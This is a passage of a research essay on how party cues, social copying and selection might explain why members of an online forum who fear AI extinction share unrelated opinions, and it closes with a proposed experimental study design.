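The original experiment changed more than the label, because the news reports also quoted politicians and the quotations changed with the label. Cohen therefore ran a version that gave only the percentage of each party in favor. Among 29 liberals, support for the generous plan was 5.20 without a label and 4.07 with the news that Democrats opposed it. That gap is 1.1 points, compared with about 1.6 in the version with quotations, so the label alone seems to account for most of the effect. But the main experiment had only about nine students for each combination of plan,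 label and ideology. The students were also unusually partisan, and few real bills split the parties by 95% to 10%.

### Later tests of party cues

*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* summarises a larger body of research in which political scientists found the same tendency outside Cohen's psychology classes. It describes a 2019 study by Barber and Pope, in which partisans who saw the president's position moved towards it whether it was liberal or conservative. The effect was clearer for Donald Trump, but Democrats also followed Barack Obama. Critics have objected that such studies used a handful of issues that may not be typical. *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* reports four experiments designed to meet this criticism, which found that the two groups responded to party cues in mostly the same way.

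Cohen found that the content of a policy hardly matters, but two large experiments suggest that this finding is less general than it seemed. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. The second result counts against the idea that people follow their party mainly because they are too lazy to think.

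If the same holds for AI, regular readers of LessWrong should rely less on a writer's name when judging a familiar argument about extinction than when judging an immigration policy they know little about. Group influence would then be strongest on opinions far removed from AI. However, policy details can also signal a group. Someone who reads that a bill would tax data centres may guess which party wrote it, even if the researcher has removed the label.

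### Ten parallel worlds

Cohen's students already knew what each party stood for. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) studied how parties come to take sides on issues that nobody has thought about before. Macy had also worked on the latte simulation, in which simulated people copied their companions, but the 2019 study observed copying among real people.

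In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans to ten "worlds" of equal size. Participants said whether they agreed with up to 20 statements about unfamiliar issues, chosen because pretests had shown little partisan lean. In two of the worlds, people answered independently. In the other eight, each person saw whether earlier Democrats or Republicans in that world had been more likely to agree with a statement, and each new answer updated what the next person saw. Participants did not know that other worlds existed.

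In the worlds with signals, 62% of answers matched the earlier majority of the person's own party, compared with 51% in the independent worlds. This modest influence widened the average gap between the parties from 10 to 29 percentage points among people who identified strongly with a party, and from 8 to 21 points among the rest.

Chance largely determined which party took which side. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree differed between worlds. The first ten answers to a statement in a world predicted how the parties there would later divide on it (r = 0.67) much better than the answers in the independent worlds did (r = 0.18).

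At least one of the statements, about robot lawyers, concerned AI. In one world, most Democrats agreed with it and most Republicans disagreed. Democrats there also backed statements about licensed jurors and group loyalty, while Republicans backed statements about great books, obedience and petrol engines. A commentator in that world could have attributed the split over robot lawyers to Democrats' openness to change. But robot lawyers are an everyday use of AI, so this result is not evidence about fear of extinction from AI.

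The experiment also produced belief clusters like Nora's and Paul's. Of the 190 possible pairs of statements, 129 were clearly correlated in at least one of the worlds with signals. For example, the correlation between support for banning cryptocurrencies and the belief that life will be better in 100 years was −0.23 in one world and 0.20 in another. On average, the correlations in one world explained only 3% of the variation in the correlations in another.

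A minority of loyal followers could produce correlations of this size. Suppose 24% of people follow their party on everything and the other 76% answer by tossing a coin. About 62% of all answers will then match the party, as in the experiment. Answers to any two statements on which the parties disagree will correlate at 0.24 if one party supports both, and at −0.24 if each party supports one.

In a second experiment, 2,310 people competed for $100 by predicting which party would agree with each statement, and had to pick an explanation for the parties' positions before giving their own opinion. This drew attention to the statements themselves and weakened the copying, which made the result less arbitrary. The independent worlds now predicted the outcome better (r = 0.69) than the first ten people did (r = 0.42). In the first experiment, the early answers had been the better predictor. The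 article gives two values for the independent worlds' correlation in that experiment, 0.18 and 0.43, but the comparison holds under either figure. Macy and colleagues conclude that chance decides which side a party takes only when social influence is stronger than an issue's own appeal.

The experiments probably exaggerate some influences and leave out others. The questions began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican", which reminded participants of their party loyalties. But participants couldn't talk to one another, and no politicians or journalists campaigned for either side.

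Something similar may have happened when American liberals became more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. If a few prominent people had spoken in a different order, conservatives might have become the worried side. But history happened only once, so polls can't show whether that would have happened.

### When following others is reasonable

Cohen's students may have been sensibly trusting their party rather than following it out of blind loyalty. A student who knows little about welfare budgets may know that her party's legislators share her values and pay people to read the details. If they support a plan that looks harsh, she has some reason to think it is better than it looks. Cohen argues that people can usually assume that members of their own group have a similar moral outlook.

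Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a person should change an estimate after hearing someone else's opinion. If Nora thinks a claim is 30% likely, and a source who gets such questions right 80% of the time tells her it is true, she should raise her estimate to 63%. If the source is right only half the time, her estimate should stay at 30%. The source's group matters to the calculation only as a clue to accuracy, so it should have very little effect once Nora has good evidence of accuracy itself. Researchers can therefore separate trust in a source's competence from loyalty to the source's group by varying competence and group independently.

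*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) used a task unrelated to politics. Participants tried to learn by trial and error which coloured shapes were "blaps", but no rule distinguished them, so everyone was guessing. Between shapes, they answered questions about politics. They also saw the answers of four other "participants", which were computer programs. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions, and two on 20%. Within each pair, one program classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%.

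Participants then classified new shapes and could choose which of two sources to consult each time. They expected a larger bonus for doing well. In the first experiment, 97 people reached this stage, with these results:

| Source | Share of choices | Perceived competence at the task (0–100) | Changed answer when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 33% | 75 | 62% |
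| Like-minded, but guessing | 30% | 69 | 57% |
| Opposed, but accurate | 24% | 63 | 58% |
| Opposed and guessing | 13% | 56 | 42% |

People preferred accurate sources, but they also preferred politically like-minded ones. They more often consulted a like-minded source that was guessing than an accurate source with opposite politics, and they thought the guesser was better at the task. But once they had heard an answer, they were about as likely to change their minds for either source.

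No sensible belief about how politics relates to skill at judging coloured shapes would justify these choices. Each participant saw 20 shape answers from every source, of which an accurate source would typically get 16 right and a guessing one 10. If every source is either 80% accurate or guessing, the two records favour the accurate source over the guesser by 4,096 to 1. To still trust a like-minded guesser more than an accurate opponent, a participant would have to start out more than 98% sure that the like-minded source was skilled, and just as sure that the opponent wasn't.

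A better defence is that participants may have forgotten how accurate each source was. The sources' answers appeared for only a second each, among 160 questions, and someone who had lost track might fall back on a general impression. The way Marks and colleagues chose participants also favoured political similarity. To continue, people had to identify almost perfectly which sources were more similar to them politically, but they didn't have to show that they knew which sources were accurate. Of the original 154 people, 57 failed the similarity test.

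In a second experiment, with 101 people at the final stage, participants again preferred both accuracy and political similarity. There was weaker evidence this time that they favoured the like-minded guesser over the accurate opponent. They chose the guesser 27% of the time and the opponent 23%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

In both experiments, people preferred like-minded sources partly because they mistakenly believed those sources were more competent. Someone with this belief would sincerely say that she follows people because they are usually right. If Nora admires the forum's regulars for their views on AI, the same error could lead her to overrate their judgment on immigration.

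The error can work in the other direction too. *Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024) added a position on social policy to a message about economic policy. People who disagreed with the social position became more likely to reject the economic content. Some of this could be reasonable, since a person who seems wrong about one thing may be wrong about another. But the responses regularly differed from what Bayesian explanations would predict, and Bonomi proposed a model based on identity instead. By the same logic, adding a paragraph in favour of immigration to a warning about AI might make people like Paul less worried about AI.

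People loyal to one side still respond to opponents. Hertz (2021) repeated an experiment by Anthony Fowler and William Howell and also found that partisans updated their policy preferences in response to leaders of both parties. Studies like this need to record the direction of each change, because moving towards an opponent's position suggests that a person treats the opponent as a source of information, while moving away suggests hostility or distrust.

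If the question is whether to pause AI development, a participant who knows exactly how competent an expert is may still reasonably care whether the expert wants the same future as they do. The test is cleaner for factual claims, such as the chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control by 2030, because only accuracy should matter there.

### Experiments on AI itself

Experiments that vary the party or messenger behind a warning about AI are hard to find. Field's small test on AI experts varied what they read but not who was said to have written it, and it found no clear effect.

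A recent experiment is closer to Marks's work than to a test of AI-risk messages, because it measured which AI systems Americans chose, not how they judged claims about extinction. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes this earlier research, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. About 71% returned to a model they had preferred before. Political identity could predict these choices for several reasons, since real AI systems differ in quality as well as reputation and people bring their own experience of them.

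Some people suspect that the public discounts warnings about AI because the best-known messengers are mostly men who work with technology. Women in Travis M.'s sample were slightly more worried than men, the opposite of what one might expect if that were true, but women may have other reasons to worry and still discount those messengers. A direct test would show participants the same warning and randomly vary the person it is attributed to.

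The same method would work for party. Researchers could find a Republican and a Democrat who both endorse a particular warning, then randomly choose which name each reader sees. To help interpret a null result, they should also test party labels on an ordinary tax proposal. If the labels changed people's views on tax but not on AI, that would suggest that AI risk was not yet associated with either party. If the labels changed neither, readers may not have noticed them.

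### Who should take part in a combined study

No single experiment can explain a belief cluster, because a cue might move opinions today even if selection created the cluster years ago. A combined study could recruit 1,200 current members of a forum, 600 former members and 1,200 people who have never joined. About a quarter of the current members should have registered within the past month, so that researchers can see what newcomers think before the forum has much chance to influence them.

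The non-members should come from a random sample of the public and match the members in age, sex, education and country. Researchers shouldn't match them on religion or trust in long arguments, because the forum may have changed both in its members.

Former members of the forum can help separate reasoning from identity, because loyalty should fade after people leave, whereas a habit of reasoning may last. Those who left for reasons unconnected with the forum, such as a new baby, are the most informative. People who left after a quarrel about immigration would mainly show who finds the forum uncomfortable.

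### What the study should measure

Researchers should ask separately about extinction, lesser catastrophes, everyday harms and support for a pause, so that they don't confuse different kinds of concern. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would see each agree-or-disagree statement worded the opposite way.

Independent judges should choose the distant opinions before anyone collects data. Twenty people from outside the forum, half of them worried about AI and half not, could each judge 60 candidate opinions. They would say how much learning that each opinion was true should change the probability of extinction from AI, a question based on Hedden's definition of relatedness. The twelve distant opinions would be chosen from those that nearly all judges considered irrelevant. The study would also include cryonics and a few other related opinions for comparison.

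Researchers could combine the twelve opinions into one score that predicts extinction concern. They would use half of the members to choose the weights and the other half to test the score, then swap the halves. The study is meant to explain the correlation between this score and extinction concern. If that correlation is practically zero among members, the forum has no link to explain.

Participants would also take tests of calibration and thinking style, and say how far they trust long arguments on subjects other than AI. To measure identification, researchers would ask them how much membership in their group matters to them and how they feel about rival groups. Researchers should use several questions for each trait to reduce measurement error. Participants should answer these questions a week before the experiment, so that they aren't reminded of their loyalties just as they see a source.

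### The experimental part

Each participant would read an unfamiliar argument for a factual claim about AI. The researchers would randomly vary three things: whether the person endorsing the argument belongs to the forum or to a rival group, whether that person got 16 or 10 of 20 earlier forecasts right, and whether the argument is sound or contains a serious flaw. Some participants would see no source.

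The study should also include six invented issues on which no group has taken a position. Three would depend on a general premise. One example is whether an imaginary town should spend a tenth of its budget to remove a 1% chance of a flood that would destroy it. The other three would not depend on a general premise. One of these could be whether the town should number its houses from the river or the railway station.

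Members would first answer all six without a source. They would then learn that a well-known member supports one side, chosen by coin toss. The endorsements can be genuine if the researchers ask many well-known members beforehand and use issues on which those members disagree. Fake endorsements can make participants suspicious. In one of Cohen's replications, six people who saw party labels had to be removed for suspicion, compared with one person who didn't see them. Removing more people from one group than from the other can undo the benefit of random assignment.

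Six months later, everyone would answer the main questions again, including those who had since left the forum. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* explains that a second survey matters because an effect that is large at first but mostly gone ten minutes later would be weak evidence that cues shape people's opinions.

Before collecting data, the researchers would publish a plan that fixes the questions, scoring, control variables and rules for excluding people. It should also set the size below which a correlation counts as negligible. With 1,200 members, a true correlation above 0.10 would be unlikely if the measured one were below about 0.04.

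### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that the link exists among current members and that only one explanation is at work.

| Part of the study | Shared reasoning | Shared identity | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched non-members | The link appears among those who reason as members do | The link is weak or absent, unless rival groups outside the forum hold the same packages | The link is weaker or absent |
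| Members in their first month | The link appears if they already have the habit or premise | The link is weak and grows with time on the forum | The link is already at full strength |
| Former members | The link lasts | The link fades as loyalty fades | The link depends on who left |
| Different kinds of AI risk | The link is strongest for the risk that depends on the premise | The link is strongest for the risk that marks membership | The link is strongest for the risk that draws people to the forum |
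| Distant opinions and related ones | Related opinions, such as cryonics, show a stronger link | Opinions on which the forum has a known position show a stronger link | Opinions that affect joining show a stronger link |
| Reasoning tests and premises held constant | The link nearly disappears | The link changes little, unless the group taught the premises | The link changes little, unless reasoning affects joining |
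| Identification held constant | The link changes little | The link nearly disappears | The link may shrink, grow or reverse |
| Argument about AI with a named source | Soundness and competence matter, but group doesn't once competence is known | People favour their own group even when they know the source's competence | No particular effect |
| Invented issues without a source | Answers go with AI concern only where the premise applies | Answers have no link with AI concern | Answers have no link, unless they reflect a trait that affects joining |
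| Invented issues after a random endorsement | Answers change little, unless members have reason to trust the endorser | Members follow the endorsement, whichever side it supports | Answers don't change |
| Second survey | People who change a premise change the opinions that depend on it | Members move towards the forum's positions | The link changes only because people leave |

The invented issues are especially useful because members can't have joined the forum over them or already learned the approved answer. If members who fear extinction also favour flood protection before they see an endorsement, the most likely reason is a shared premise. If the endorsement alone makes members split over how an imaginary town numbers its houses, the researchers have observed a group position forming.

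### Which results would count against each explanation

Shared reasoning would fail as an explanation if controlling for good measures of reasoning and premises left the link between AI views and other opinions almost unchanged, and if AI concern was unrelated to answers on the flood question before participants saw an endorsement. Either result alone would be less decisive, because the researchers may have measured the wrong reasoning habit or invented a poor question.

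The results would count most strongly against shared identity if members noticed the endorsements but ignored them, the link was equally strong among people who identify strongly and weakly with the forum, and it didn't grow after people joined. If members followed only competent sources, regardless of group, the study would support reasonable trust and count against loyalty, though social learning could still have spread the opinions.

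The selection explanation would fail if a representative sample of the public showed the same link as the forum. It would also fail if newcomers showed no link when they joined but the same people showed one by the second survey. Either result would apply only to the forum studied, not to every community where people talk about AI.

A mix of causes is more likely than a single one. Suppose the link is 0.08 among matched non-members, 0.13 among newcomers and 0.20 among established members. Something outside the forum, such as a shared premise, could account for the 0.08. Selection could account for the additional 0.05 among newcomers, and influence within the forum could account for the further 0.07 among established members. These estimates are rough because opinions may vary more widely in some groups than in others, and because the established members are those who chose to stay.

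Explanations can also depend on each other, in which case subtraction cannot separate their effects. Opertti and Johnston (2026) found that party cues strengthened the relationship between openness, a personality trait, and people's policy preferences, possibly more so among people who follow politics closely. Messages tailored to personality had no detectable effect on the relationship. If open-minded members of the forum were more worried about AI only when they knew the forum's position, their way of thinking and their membership would both be needed to explain the worry.
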